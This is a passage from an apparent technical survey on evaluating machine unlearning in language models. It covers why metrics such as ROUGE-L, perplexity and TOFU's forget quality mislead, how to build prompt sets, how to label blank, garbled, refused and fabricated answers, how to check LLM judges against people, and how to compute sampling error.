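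Ko and colleagues also ran LLMU three times updating all of the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones. In these runs, 21% to 24% of adjacent answers got the lowest grade, depending on which of three language models graded them. Grades were similar across the graders but varied between runs, with a mean of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 2.1, so a single run gives only a rough idea of a method's damage.

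Retraining on the failed questions didn't solve the problem. Ordinary training on them removed all the lowest grades on the adjacent questions, but the model again gave harmful answers to 10% of the forget prompts. When it was trained to match the original model's predictions instead, harmful answers returned for 90% of those prompts. In both cases, a new search found more questions that the model failed.

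The researchers then added failed questions to the retain set and unlearned again from the start. Over three rounds, the share of adjacent answers with the lowest grade went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%.

### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared multiple-choice and written tests for 12 unlearning methods, using Llama-3 8B Instruct and the WMDP biology questions. In one example, the original model correctly chose B, "Re-creating dangerous pathogens". The NPO and RMU models both chose D, so both would count as having forgotten the answer on a multiple-choice test. When asked for a written answer, the NPO model repeated "@nate" and the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone".

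The scores behind these answers explain the difference. NPO pushed the scores of all four letters close to zero and made them nearly equal, while meaningless tokens, which play no part in a multiple-choice test, scored much higher. RMU kept the letters' scores closer to their original pattern but changed which letter scored highest.

The same gap appeared in tests of what the models should have kept. NPO and RMU had similar averages across three multiple-choice tests, but NPO did much worse on two tests that require writing: IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Averaging may have hidden part of the damage, because NPO scored well below RMU on one of the multiple-choice tests, MMLU (0.46 against 0.60).

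Multiple-choice tests can also make an unlearned model look less changed than it is. A model trained to refuse can decline to answer in writing and still pick the right letter, and refusal methods scored poorly at forgetting on these tests. Their results varied much more on the written test. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a refusal to the original answer, was the best of them and also stayed close to the original model on IFEval and GSM8K.

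The written test of forgetting has its own weaknesses. Its prompt listed options A to D and gave two examples of how to pick one, although Fan and colleagues call the test open-ended. They used a classifier to decide whether the correct answer followed from the model's output. Under this rule, an output of "@nate", a refusal and a false answer all count as forgetting. Having the model write its answers helps only if the tester also records how they fail.

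### Why word overlap misleads

Many unlearning benchmarks compare the model's answer with a reference answer using ROUGE-L. This score is based on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. ROUGE-L recall divides its length by the length of the reference:

$$R = \frac{\text{words in the longest common subsequence}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

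Take "She was born in Graz" as the reference for Ilse Brandt's birthplace. The table ignores capital letters and punctuation.

| Answer | Form | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Graz | Correct | 1.0 |
| She was born in Lyon | Fabrication | 0.8 |
| She was born in Europe | Vague | 0.8 |
| She was born in | Cut off | 0.8 |
| I don't know where she was born | Refusal | 0.6 |
| Graz | Correct | 0.2 |
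| (no text) | Blank | 0 |

ROUGE-L gives every word the same weight, but only one word in this reference, "Graz", gives her birthplace. Three different failures score 0.8, while the correct one-word answer scores 0.2. No pass mark can separate the correct answer from the failures, because any mark low enough to accept "Graz" also accepts "She was born in Lyon".

Some testers use the F-measure, which also counts the share of the answer's words that match. This penalises padding but not falsehood. The correct answer "Graz" rises to 0.33, while the false answer "She was born in Lyon" stays at 0.8.

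The effect of these errors depends on whether the model should know the fact. If Brandt is in the retain set, the high score for "Lyon" makes it look like preserved knowledge. If she is in the forget set, the low score for "Graz" makes the fact look mostly forgotten, even though the answer reveals all of it.

The problem grows with longer references. If one word out of 20 carries the fact and the model gets only that word wrong, the answer still scores 0.95. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, found answers like this on TOFU that kept the reference's format but changed the crucial fact. ROUGE-L counted them as failures to forget.

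Rezaei and colleagues instead had GPT-4o judge whether the model's answer was closest in meaning to the true answer, one of several false answers, or the answer of a model never trained on the forget set.

Singh and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with human verdicts on 360 answers and found that the two agreed poorly. A language model used as a judge agreed with the human verdicts much better, though testers need to check such judges too. Replacing ROUGE-L with the judge also changed the ranking of methods on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people.

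### Why repetition can look fluent

Testers often use perplexity to check whether a model still writes normally. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

N is the number of tokens, and p_i is the probability the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8. The lowest possible value is 1, and testers usually read low values as a sign of fluent text.

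Repetition is easy to predict. Once a text has repeated "always" several times, another "always" is very likely. Suppose the first five tokens of a 50-token answer have a probability of 0.01 each and the other 45, all repeats, have a probability of 0.99 each. The perplexity is only about 1.6, because it averages over all the tokens and most of them are repeats.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues measured this effect on KnowUnDo, a benchmark with questions about invented people's private details. After unlearning with GA and a retain loss, the perplexity of Llama-2-7B's answers to forget questions fell from 8.60 to 1.33, which means the average token probability rose from about 0.12 to about 0.75. But GPT-4o's fluency rating for the answers fell from 4.90 out of 5 to 1.01.

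Perplexity can also make readable text look broken. On TOFU, a version of NPO with a KL retain term had a mean perplexity of more than a billion on forget questions, but GPT-4o rated its fluency at 3.76, which suggests mostly readable text. A few extreme answers could explain such a mean. One answer in 200 with a perplexity of 200 billion would bring the mean to a billion by itself, so the median would be a safer summary.

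Xu, Zhao and colleagues tried to improve on perplexity by combining it with two measures of vocabulary in a "linguistic score". On KnowUnDo this worked as intended, with the GA model scoring 0.03 and the original 0.15. But the score is a harmonic mean of the three measures, so one very low value can pull it almost to zero. On TOFU, a GA model that produced gibberish, with a fluency rating of 1.03, scored 0.02, while the mostly readable NPO model scored only about 0.000000002.

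An empty answer has no tokens and therefore no perplexity. If the software leaves such answers out of the average, a model with many blanks can appear perfectly fluent. Even a reliable fluency score would miss fabrications. "She was born in Lyon" is as easy to read as the true answer, so the score would not separate model B from the original.

General accuracy tests can miss degraded answers. Xu and colleagues also had three volunteers rate the unlearned models' answers. After GA, fluency fell from 5.00 to 1.02 out of 5, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 45.2% to 44.2%. The volunteers' ratings mostly reflect answers about forgotten material, but GPT-4o's fluency ratings on the retain set also fell, from 4.99 to 1.39, after GA with an ordinary retain loss.

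### Low scores that hide a collapse or a leak

Testers want low probability and low word overlap on the forget set. Both can fall because the model has collapsed or because it now expresses the same fact in other words.

Li, Wang and colleagues found both cases on TOFU. The GA model answered a question about an author's parents by repeating "always". This useless answer scored 0.00 for both probability and ROUGE-L, the best possible scores for forgetting.

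The NPO model's reply "She mainly writes in English" scored 0.20 on ROUGE-L, down from 1.00 before unlearning, because it is much shorter than the original sentence. Li, Wang and colleagues call it spurious unlearning when the scores indicate success although the model still reveals the information.

Other answers showed the same pattern. A language model rated NPO's answers as considerably closer in meaning to the originals than the answers of a model retrained without the forget set.

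A tester who ranked the two models by ROUGE-L would prefer GA, which scores 0.00, to NPO, which scores 0.20, but ROUGE-L doesn't measure which failure matters more. NPO's leak is more serious for a privacy request, while GA's collapse is more serious for a user who needs a readable reply.

### How the reference wording changes the result

TOFU's main forgetting score, forget quality, depends on the wording of the correct answer. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* that rewording that answer can greatly change the result.

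The calculation begins with a truth ratio for each forget question:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{mean of } P(\text{wrong answer})^{1/n} \text{ over several wrong answers}}{P(\text{paraphrased correct answer})^{1/n}}$$

P is the probability the model gives to the whole answer, and n is its number of tokens. Raising P to the power 1/n keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens. A higher truth ratio means the model gives relatively more probability to the wrong answers.

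The software then uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of a model trained without the forget set. Forget quality is the base-10 logarithm of the test's p-value. A score near 0 means the test finds little difference between the two models, and a large negative score means they clearly differ.

Cho and colleagues used GA to remove 1% of the TOFU authors from Llama-3.1-8B. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the unlearned model scored −31.05 when they replaced the paraphrased correct answers with the original wording. The model still reproduced some forget answers word for word, including a sentence about the jobs of one author's parents.

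The paraphrased score of −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, far below the usual threshold of 0.05 (a score of −1.3), so anyone who read it as a p-value already had reason for concern. The improvement in the score was misleading because it suggested that the model had forgotten much of the material, when it could still recite it.

In Cho and colleagues' case, a score based on paraphrases missed a word-for-word leak, whereas in the case Li, Wang and colleagues found, a score based on the original wording missed a paraphrased leak. Comparing answers with both the original wording and paraphrases would catch these two cases, but a model can express the same fact in many other ways.

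Cho and colleagues therefore propose a measure, FADE, that needs no reference answers. It samples 100 answers per question from the unlearned model and 100 from a model trained without the forget set, then compares the probabilities that the two models give to each answer:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim r}\left[\log \frac{r(x)}{u(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim u}\left[\log \frac{u(x)}{r(x)}\right]$$

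r(x) is the probability of answer x under the model trained without the forget set, and u(x) is its probability under the unlearned model. FADE is 0 when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. By this measure, many unlearned models were further from the model trained without the forget set than the original model was before unlearning, even where their forget quality had improved.

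FADE is useful on small benchmarks such as TOFU, where researchers can train the comparison model. Training one for a large commercial model would mean doing the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. FADE also gives only a distance, which could be the same for a model that leaves blanks and one that invents birthplaces. A tester would still have to read and classify their answers to tell them apart.

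## Setting up the test and labelling the answers

To tell such models apart, a tester has to collect written answers and label each failure. The failure counts depend on which questions the tester asks, which of them the original model could answer, and how the software generates the text.

### Choosing the prompts

A useful test includes questions about the forget set, adjacent facts and unrelated facts, plus requests for longer texts such as biographies. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) divides the questions more finely. One of its forget topics is the Challenger disaster, in which a US space shuttle broke apart in 1986. The table adapts the paper's examples and adds a long-form request.

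| Prompt group | Example |
|---|---|
| Forget, direct | How many seconds after liftoff did Challenger break apart? |
| Forget, reverse | Which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff? |
| Forget, indirect | How long into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 happen? |
| Adjacent in topic | In what year did the shuttle Challenger first fly? |
| Adjacent in form | How many seconds did Usain Bolt need to run 100 metres? |
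| Adjacent in wording | How deep is the Challenger Deep in the Pacific? |
| Unrelated | In what year did Julius Caesar die? |
| Long-form | Write a short biography of the astronaut Sally Ride. |

Testing with direct questions alone can make a model seem to have forgotten far more than it has. Peleg and colleagues unlearned this topic from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using only direct questions as forget material. The model unlearned with representation misdirection (RMU) then revealed 4% of the facts when asked direct questions, but 100% when asked reverse ones.

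Gradient ascent (GA) with a retain loss cut accuracy from 36% to 6% on questions of similar form, and from 44% to zero on other facts about the shuttle. The model's accuracy rose from 27.7% to 44.9% on reworded questions from the retain training data, so this narrower test missed the damage.

Test questions should cover facts that the engineers did not train on. Singh and colleagues held back whole topics. They trained on retain questions about missions such as Apollo 11 and tested on Apollo 17 and the Mir space station. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between people, places and things. For each forgotten fact, the paper samples 30 others within three links of that fact's subject or object. It leaves out facts from which the model could work out the forgotten one, since losing those may be intended.

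Prompts should also reveal nothing about the answer. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) recommends adding as little information as possible and testing the formats that users will use. A question about "the Graz-born astronomer Ilse Brandt" would reveal her birthplace. Singh and colleagues sometimes put three retain questions and their answers before a forget question to elicit a reply. This helps find leaks, but few users would type such a prompt, so its results should be counted separately.

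Testers usually ask each question in several wordings. Peleg and colleagues count a forget fact as forgotten only if no wording gets the model to reveal it, but average the results on retain questions. Suppose a model reveals a fact in 5% of its answers, independently each time. Over 15 wordings, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The strict count suits a privacy request, but a breakdown of what users typically read should use the average.

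### Predicting which facts are at risk

A test can't cover everything a model should keep, so it would help to predict where unlearning is likely to do damage. Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to do this in *PREUNLEARN*. They drew 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each from ten topic clusters. They unlearned each set separately from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GA, negative preference optimization (NPO) and UNDIAL, which trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the forget tokens.

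The damage shrank with distance from the forget set but did not disappear. With GA on Llama, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget passages, 3.8-fold on other passages from the same cluster and 2.4-fold on passages from other clusters.

Su and colleagues then trained regression models to predict how much of the damage would spread to a given set of passages. The strongest single predictor was the distance between that set's average embedding and the forget set's. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The damage was greater for sets closer to the forget set.

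The paper gives conflicting figures for how well the predictions rank the risks. Its text reports correlations, where 1 is a perfect ranking, of up to 0.93 for GA and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both models. One of its tables gives 0.54 for GA and 0.59 for UNDIAL on Llama, under what should be the same procedure. These lower figures are safer to rely on. In the same table, embedding distance alone scores 0.43 for GA, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL.

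The full predictor also has to be trained on earlier unlearning runs with the same model and method (90 in this case), which few testers will have. Embedding distance needs no such runs, so a tester can use it to include more questions on nearby topics. Su and colleagues measured perplexity rather than written answers, so embedding distance can't predict whether the model will go blank or fabricate. When they also tested GA on Llama with multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget passages, 3.6 on the same cluster and 2.9 on other clusters, so by this measure unlearning harmed nearby topics only slightly more than distant ones.

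A tester who adds high-risk questions still needs a random sample of retained facts, because high-risk questions alone would overstate the typical damage. The prompts that Ko and colleagues found by searching for failures would overstate it too.

### Keeping only facts the original model knew

Before unlearning, the Llama model in Peleg and colleagues' test answered 51.1% of the retain questions correctly. A tester who counted every wrong answer after unlearning as damage would blame unlearning for about half the questions, even if unlearning had changed nothing.

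In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) count a fact as memorised only if the model states it consistently over repeated samples. They drop a fact if another model rates the sampled answers as contradicting it too strongly. They keep consistent errors because they aim to remove whatever the model would tell a user. A test for lost knowledge should require the answer to be true as well as consistent.

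One correct answer doesn't show that the original model can answer a question reliably. Suppose it answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time. If we ask each question once and keep those it gets right, about 50 remain, and the same model would get about 25 of those wrong if asked again, without any unlearning. A stricter rule is to sample ten answers to each question and keep the question if at least nine are correct. A question that the model answers correctly 98% of the time has a 98% chance of being kept, while one that it answers correctly 70% of the time has only a 15% chance. Running the original model once more on the remaining questions shows how many failures occur without unlearning.

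Removing questions the model couldn't answer before unlearning favours facts it recalls reliably. Facts it recalls less reliably may be more easily damaged, so the tester should report how many questions the filter removed. The tester should also filter the forget set, because otherwise a fact the model never learned would count as successfully unlearned.

Facts the model doesn't know can also cause damage if they are in the forget set. Kim and colleagues used GA on facts that a TOFU model had learned, then repeated the run with a forget set that also contained an equal number of facts the model had never seen. After 60 steps, the average probability of the retained answers was 0.66 in the first run and 0.41 in the second.

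### Choosing the comparison

For retained facts, the right comparison is with the original model's answers. This shows what changed, but not whether the forget loss caused the change. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, notes that on benchmarks such as TOFU, where the model has only recently learned the material, some of the forgetting may be the kind that any further training can cause. Training a copy of the original model on neutral text for the same number of steps as the unlearning run would help estimate how much.

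For the forget set, the better comparison is a model trained without it, where one exists. That model's answers may well be false. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o judge such a model's answers on TOFU, and GPT-4o classed 74% of the answers to forget questions as hallucinations. A fabrication about forgotten material therefore doesn't by itself show that unlearning went wrong. It can still be harmful, because, as Yuan and colleagues point out, people may have to reveal the true facts to correct the false ones.

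*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that a comparison with a retrained model should include the internal representations, because a model can retain recoverable traces of the deleted knowledge that don't appear in its output. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026), however, describes a case in which measurements of the original and retrained models barely differ, so an evaluator could overlook a perfect deletion.

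### Fixing the settings and saving the output

Both models need the same chat template, the markers that show where the user's message ends and the answer begins. A wrong template can make even an undamaged model give blank or rambling answers. The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, must also match. Gu and colleagues ran 1,200 questions with and without an instruction to refuse when unsure, which separates refusals caused by the instruction from those that occur without it.

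Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding. Li, Wang and colleagues prefer greedy decoding because they consider it stricter and better at exposing failures. *SoK* calls it too narrow, since a model may still give a high probability to a supposedly forgotten answer that it doesn't print. To test what users will read, the main run should use the same temperature as the version they will use, with several samples per question. A greedy run is also useful because it is easy to repeat.

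The token limit should fit the task. Peleg and colleagues allow 50 tokens because their correct answers are one to four words long. With that limit, almost any biography would stop mid-sentence, and a careless tester would count the cut as damage from unlearning. Stop rules can also mislead. If the software ends an answer at the first line break, a reply that begins with a line break will look blank.

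For every answer, the tester should save:

- the full prompt, including the template and system prompt;
- the model version, temperature, random seed and token limit;
- the raw output, before any software trims spaces or removes special tokens;
- the number of tokens and the reason generation ended (the model's own stop marker, the token limit, a stop rule or an error).

### Labelling in a fixed order

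Each answer gets the first label whose condition it meets.

| Order | Label | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blank | There are no visible characters |
| 2 | Garbled | The text has no readable meaning, or breaks down into nonsense |
| 3 | Refusal | The model says that it doesn't know or won't answer, and gives no answer |
| 4 | Cut off | The answer stops early or leaves out a requested fact that the original model supplied |
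| 5 | Fabricated | The answer contains a specific false claim |
| 6 | Vague | The answer is true or harmless, but less specific than the original model's |
| 7 | Correct | The answer gives every requested fact and makes no false claim |

Software can find the blanks, and a quick reading is enough to identify most garbled answers and refusals. Only the remaining answers need fact-checking. The judge used by Rezaei and colleagues also screens out gibberish before comparing facts. An answer that replaces a fact with a broader term, such as "Europe" for "Graz", is labelled vague rather than cut off.

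Many answers fit more than one description, so the tester should also record what the label leaves out:

| Answer | Label | Also record |
|---|---|---|
| Ilse Brandt was born in Graz in 1931 born born born born | Garbled | Correct facts |
| I'm not certain, but she was born in Graz in 1931. | Correct | Expression of doubt |
| I can't say. She was born in Linz in 1928. | Fabricated | Refusal wording |
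| Ilse Brandt was born in Linz. | Cut off | False claim |

The last row shows why one label per answer is not enough. If 40 of 200 answers are labelled "fabricated" and 12 of the cut-off answers also contain a false claim, then 26% of answers contain a false claim, but only 20% have the "fabricated" label. The results should include both figures.

Whether a mixed answer is a failure can also depend on the purpose of the question. Peleg and colleagues give the judge separate instructions for the forget and retain sets. If the model refuses and then gives the right answer, they count it as a leak on the forget set but a failure on the retain set. Their retain instructions also accept "aluminum and steel" when the correct answer is "aluminum". That is reasonable for checking whether the model still knows a fact, but it would mark some fabrications as correct.

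Another approach is to answer several yes-or-no questions about each text. The judge in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) gives each text six independent labels, including whether it names the forgotten person, whether it reveals information about them and whether it refuses. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which tests models that also read images, scores refusal, leakage and naturalness separately. Separate labels keep more detail, but their percentages don't add up to 100%. A tester can store the separate labels and use the fixed order to derive the single label from them.

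### Splitting long answers into claims

A single label gives little information about a biography with a dozen facts, some right and some wrong. The tester can instead split the biography into atomic claims, each containing one fact. Kim and colleagues write each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, and split it again if the object holds more than one fact. For example, "Brandt was born in Graz in 1931" becomes one claim about the place and one about the year.

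Two measures then describe the answer:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{expected facts stated correctly}}{\text{all expected facts}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{true specific claims}}{\text{all specific claims}}$$

*Beyond Precision* (2026) calls the first measure factual recall and builds its list of expected facts from retrieved documents. In an unlearning test, the list should contain true facts that the original model reliably includes when given the same request. The judge prompt in *LongWeave* (2025) suits this check because the judge receives a biography and a numbered list of facts, then marks each fact true or false, regardless of wording.

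Suppose the original model reliably states five facts about Ilse Brandt: she was an astronomer, was born in Graz, was born in 1931, studied in Vienna and discovered a comet. The unlearned model writes: "Ilse Brandt was an astronomer, born in Graz in 1928. She studied in Vienna and was a respected scientist." This answer gives three of the five expected facts, so coverage is 60%. It makes four specific claims, of which three are true, so precision is 75%. "A respected scientist" is too vague to count. If the tester counted it as true, this padding would raise precision to 80%.

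*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) documents this kind of inflation. In one example, the software counted two nearly identical statements that a woman was a community leader as two supported claims. In the same paper, checking claims against Wikipedia instead of the wider web lowered precision by about 20 points for methods that write long answers, because Wikipedia doesn't cover many true facts. "Unsupported" should therefore be a separate verdict from "false".

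Neither coverage nor precision is enough by itself. The most precise method in that comparison made very few claims. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) combines the two measures into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. A model with 40% coverage and 100% precision scores 0.57, and one with 80% coverage and 67% precision scores 0.73. The second scores higher even though a third of its claims are false, so the tester should report coverage, precision and the number of claims.

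A blank answer has a coverage of 0, but its precision is undefined because it makes no claims. *It's All Training* (2026) prompts models for what they know about 500 subjects and leaves a subject out of the comparison if either model makes no checkable claim about it. In an unlearning test, that rule would discard the blank answers, but measuring coverage keeps them in the results.

### Checking an LLM judge against people

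Most testers use an LLM judge because labelling thousands of answers by hand is slow. People should first label a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts or the model's name. In Singh and colleagues' check, six people saw 360 answers with the judge's verdicts and said whether each verdict was correct. Pairs of reviewers agreed 97.8% of the time on average, but seeing the verdicts may have swayed them all in the same direction.

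A judge can be reliable on one task and poor on another. Peleg and colleagues asked 14 people to decide whether answers were gibberish, and to choose the better of two answers to the same question. On gibberish, the judge and the people differed in only 4 of 278 cases. Three people rated each item, except for a few items that all 14 rated. The raters were unanimous on 95.9% of the gibberish items but 54.1% of the quality comparisons.

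The judge's average quality score was close to the human one, 47.3% against 44.1%, but it scored one unlearning method too low and another too high. Swapping the order of the two answers also produced conflicting verdicts for 55.3% of pairs, excluding those the judge called a tie in both orders. Evaluators can therefore let a judge apply the garbled label with some confidence, but they should not use an overall quality score to choose between models.

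The judge's agreement with people has to be high for each label, not just overall. Suppose 10 of 200 answers are vague and the judge labels them all as "correct". If it makes no other mistakes, it agrees with people on 95% of the answers but finds none of the vague ones. For each label, the tester should report the share of the judge's labels that people confirm and the share of people's labels that the judge matches. Rare labels need extra examples, because even with 50 answers, an agreement of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

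These shares also depend on how common the label is. Gu and colleagues detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I don't know". On 4,000 answers, GPT-4.1-mini confirmed 87.6% of the refusals the search found, and the search found 90.6% of those GPT-4.1-mini identified. The search also flagged 2.3% of the answers GPT-4.1-mini didn't label as refusals. If a model refused only 2% of the time, the same error rates would mean that more than half of the flagged answers weren't refusals. The search also flags any answer that begins with "No", which may be the correct reply to a yes-or-no question. GPT-4.1-mini can mislabel answers too, so this check doesn't replace human labels.

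### Sampling error and paired comparisons

If 40 of 200 answers are fabrications, the rate is 20%, but another 200 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different result. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{200}} \approx \pm 0.055$$

or about 5.5 percentage points, so the true rate plausibly lies between 14.5% and 25.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers. The formula fails when the count is zero. In that case 3/n gives a rough upper limit, so a model with no fabrications in 200 answers could still have a rate of 1.5%.

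The formula also assumes the answers are independent, but claims from one biography tend to be right or wrong together, as do repeated answers to one question. If 200 claims come from 20 biographies of ten claims each, and the correlation within a biography is 0.3, they carry as much information as about 54 independent claims. The margin then grows from 5.5 to about 10.7 points. The protocol in *It's All Training* allows for this by resampling whole subjects, with all their claims, 10,000 times and measuring how much the score varies. Neither calculation covers variation between unlearning runs.

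A before-and-after comparison should use the same questions for both models and compare the answers in pairs. Some questions are hard for any model, and pairing removes this shared difficulty from the error. Suppose the tester also runs 200 hard questions without filtering them. The original model fabricates on 80 and the unlearned model on 96, with 76 questions in common. Unlearning has therefore added 20 fabrications and removed 4, a net rise of 8 points. Treated as two separate samples, the rise has a margin of 9.7 points and could be chance. With b new fabrications and c removed ones, the paired margin is

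$$\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \pm\frac{1.96}{200}\sqrt{24 - \frac{16^2}{200}} \approx \pm 0.047$$

or 4.7 points, which rules out zero. Pairing also shows what replaced each correct answer. Two models with 40 fabrications each may have damaged quite different facts, and only the pairs reveal which ones.

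## Measuring blank and garbled answers

Blank and garbled answers are the easiest failures to notice, yet some of the earliest work on unlearning in language models accepted them as a good result. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, used gradient ascent (GA) to stop OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, from answering harmful requests. After about 200 training steps, the loss on the recorded harmful answers had risen above 60, but the model still wrote harmful replies. The loss measures only how unlikely those answers have become, so it can be high while the model writes other harmful text. After about 1,000 steps, the model's replies to the same requests contained only whitespace.

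Answers to ordinary questions also got worse. The paper presents three of these answers as examples of nonsense. One repeats an answer heading over and over. The other two are readable but false, so a tester should label them fabricated, not garbled. One of these calls Lyndon B. Johnson the 45th US president, when he was the 36th.

Yao and colleagues then tested removing a copyrighted book, this time with a retain loss. They trained three models on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, made them unlearn it, and gave them 200-character passages to continue. They counted a continuation as a leak if it overlapped with the real text by more than a set amount.

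| Model | Leak rate before | Leak rate after GA | Unique tokens before | Unique tokens after GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 15% | 0% | 0.828 | 0.007 |
| OPT-2.7B | 74% | 0% | 0.819 | 0.007 |
| Llama 2 7B | 81% | 0% | 0.667 | 0.007 |

The last two columns give diversity, the paper's term for the number of different tokens as a share of all tokens. One token repeated about 140 times would score 0.007. A variant that also trained the models towards irrelevant text had the same diversity and leak rates of 0% to 1%. Where a single repeated character made up more than 80% of the text, Yao and colleagues marked fluency "not meaningful". This rule is sensible because they measured fluency by perplexity, which repetition lowers.

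### When nonsense is good enough

Yao and colleagues expected this kind of output and defended it. They assumed that engineers have examples of bad answers, for instance from user reports, but no good answers to train on and no money to pay people to write any. Training can then only push the model away from the bad answers. They argue that stopping bad answers should come first, because one harmful reply among hundreds can make a user stop trusting the model, and that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one.

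Their own results weaken the case for leaving the output as nonsense. In another run, they trained OPT-1.3B to answer harmful requests with one stock refusal, a sentence that takes almost no effort to write. The model gave harmful replies to 1% of these requests, the same rate as with GA alone, but the diversity of its output was 0.864 instead of 0.118, so it avoided the repetition.

Later researchers want readable output. Li, Wang and colleagues also appeal to trust but draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that incomprehensible answers make users doubt the whole model. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) argues that degenerate text should not count as successful unlearning.

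The disagreement is partly about who is asking, because an answer of only whitespace may be acceptable to give an attacker but not a user who asks about a related fact.

### Five detectors and their blind spots

Broken answers take several forms, and no single measure detects them all. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives typical examples from four methods. GA repeated single tokens, negative preference optimization (NPO) repeated whole sentences, the paper's own method repeated phrases, and SCRUB wrote disconnected fragments.

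**Empty after trimming.** The software removes spaces and line breaks from both ends of the answer and checks whether anything is left. This finds most blanks, but common trimming functions leave some invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, so the tester should remove those as well. An answer of just a full stop also counts as non-empty under this check, but it is no more useful than a blank, so the tester should label it garbled.

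**Share of unique tokens.** This is Yao and colleagues' diversity measure. It falls when an answer repeats itself.

A 4-gram is a run of four consecutive tokens. The **share of the most frequent 4-gram** is the number of times that 4-gram occurs in the answer divided by the total number of 4-grams, which is n − 3 for an answer of n tokens.

The table applies both repetition measures to short examples, with each word counted as one token.

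| Answer | Unique tokens | Most frequent 4-gram |
|---|---|---|
| Ilse Brandt was born in Graz, Austria, in 1931. | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Ilse Brandt was born in Linz in 1928. (false) | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| She studied in Vienna. | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "born" 50 times | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| A sentence of ten different words, five times | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 50 different words in random order | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| (no text) | undefined | undefined |

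The 4-gram share works badly on short answers. "She studied in Vienna" contains only one run of four words, so it scores the same as a complete collapse. The measure also misses long repeated sentences, which the share of unique tokens catches. Neither measure catches random words or distinguishes the false answer about Linz from the true one.

The share of unique tokens can also mislead in real results. When Yao and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to unlearn harmful answers, GA raised the share from 0.355 to 0.953. They describe the output as mostly whitespace or nonsensical strings, and a string of random characters can easily contain few repeats. The share also tends to fall as answers get longer, because words such as "the" and "in" recur. A tester should therefore compare each score with those of the original model's answers of similar length, and read the text if the score differs greatly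 in either direction.

Testing on general instructions can reveal a general collapse, but it could miss a model that breaks down only near the forget set. Singh and colleagues measure repetition with an entropy score on 1,000 such instructions, and *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses the frequencies of two- and three-word sequences on the same kind of prompt.

**A gibberish classifier** is a small model trained to sort text by readability. The one in *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) has four classes: noise, word salad, mild gibberish and clean. It can catch random words, which the repetition measures miss. Its reported accuracy is 97.36% on a text classification test, but could be different on an unlearned model's output. As with the search for refusal phrases, false alarms can outnumber real cases when garbled answers are rare.

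A language model can act as a **fluency judge**, grading how natural an answer sounds. *ICU-Bench* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 (unreadable) to 2 (natural). Its prompt tells the judge to ignore correctness and to give full marks to a natural short answer, even a single number. This avoids the problems repetition measures have with short text, but a fluent fabrication also gets a 2.

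The prompt also gives a 0 to both incomplete and garbled answers, so the score mixes the two. It gives a 1 to "template-like phrasing", which could lower the score of a stock refusal. It has no rule for empty answers, so the software should find the blanks before the answers go to the judge.

Fluency grades on the forget set should be paired with a measure of forgetting. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* reports no gibberish from either a model tuned to say "I don't know" or a model that had not effectively unlearned anything. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* uses a judge to grade 200 forget-set answers twice, once for naturalness and once for distance in meaning from the forgotten answer. Nonsense should fail on naturalness, and a paraphrase of the forgotten answer should fail on distance.

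### A better score with worse text

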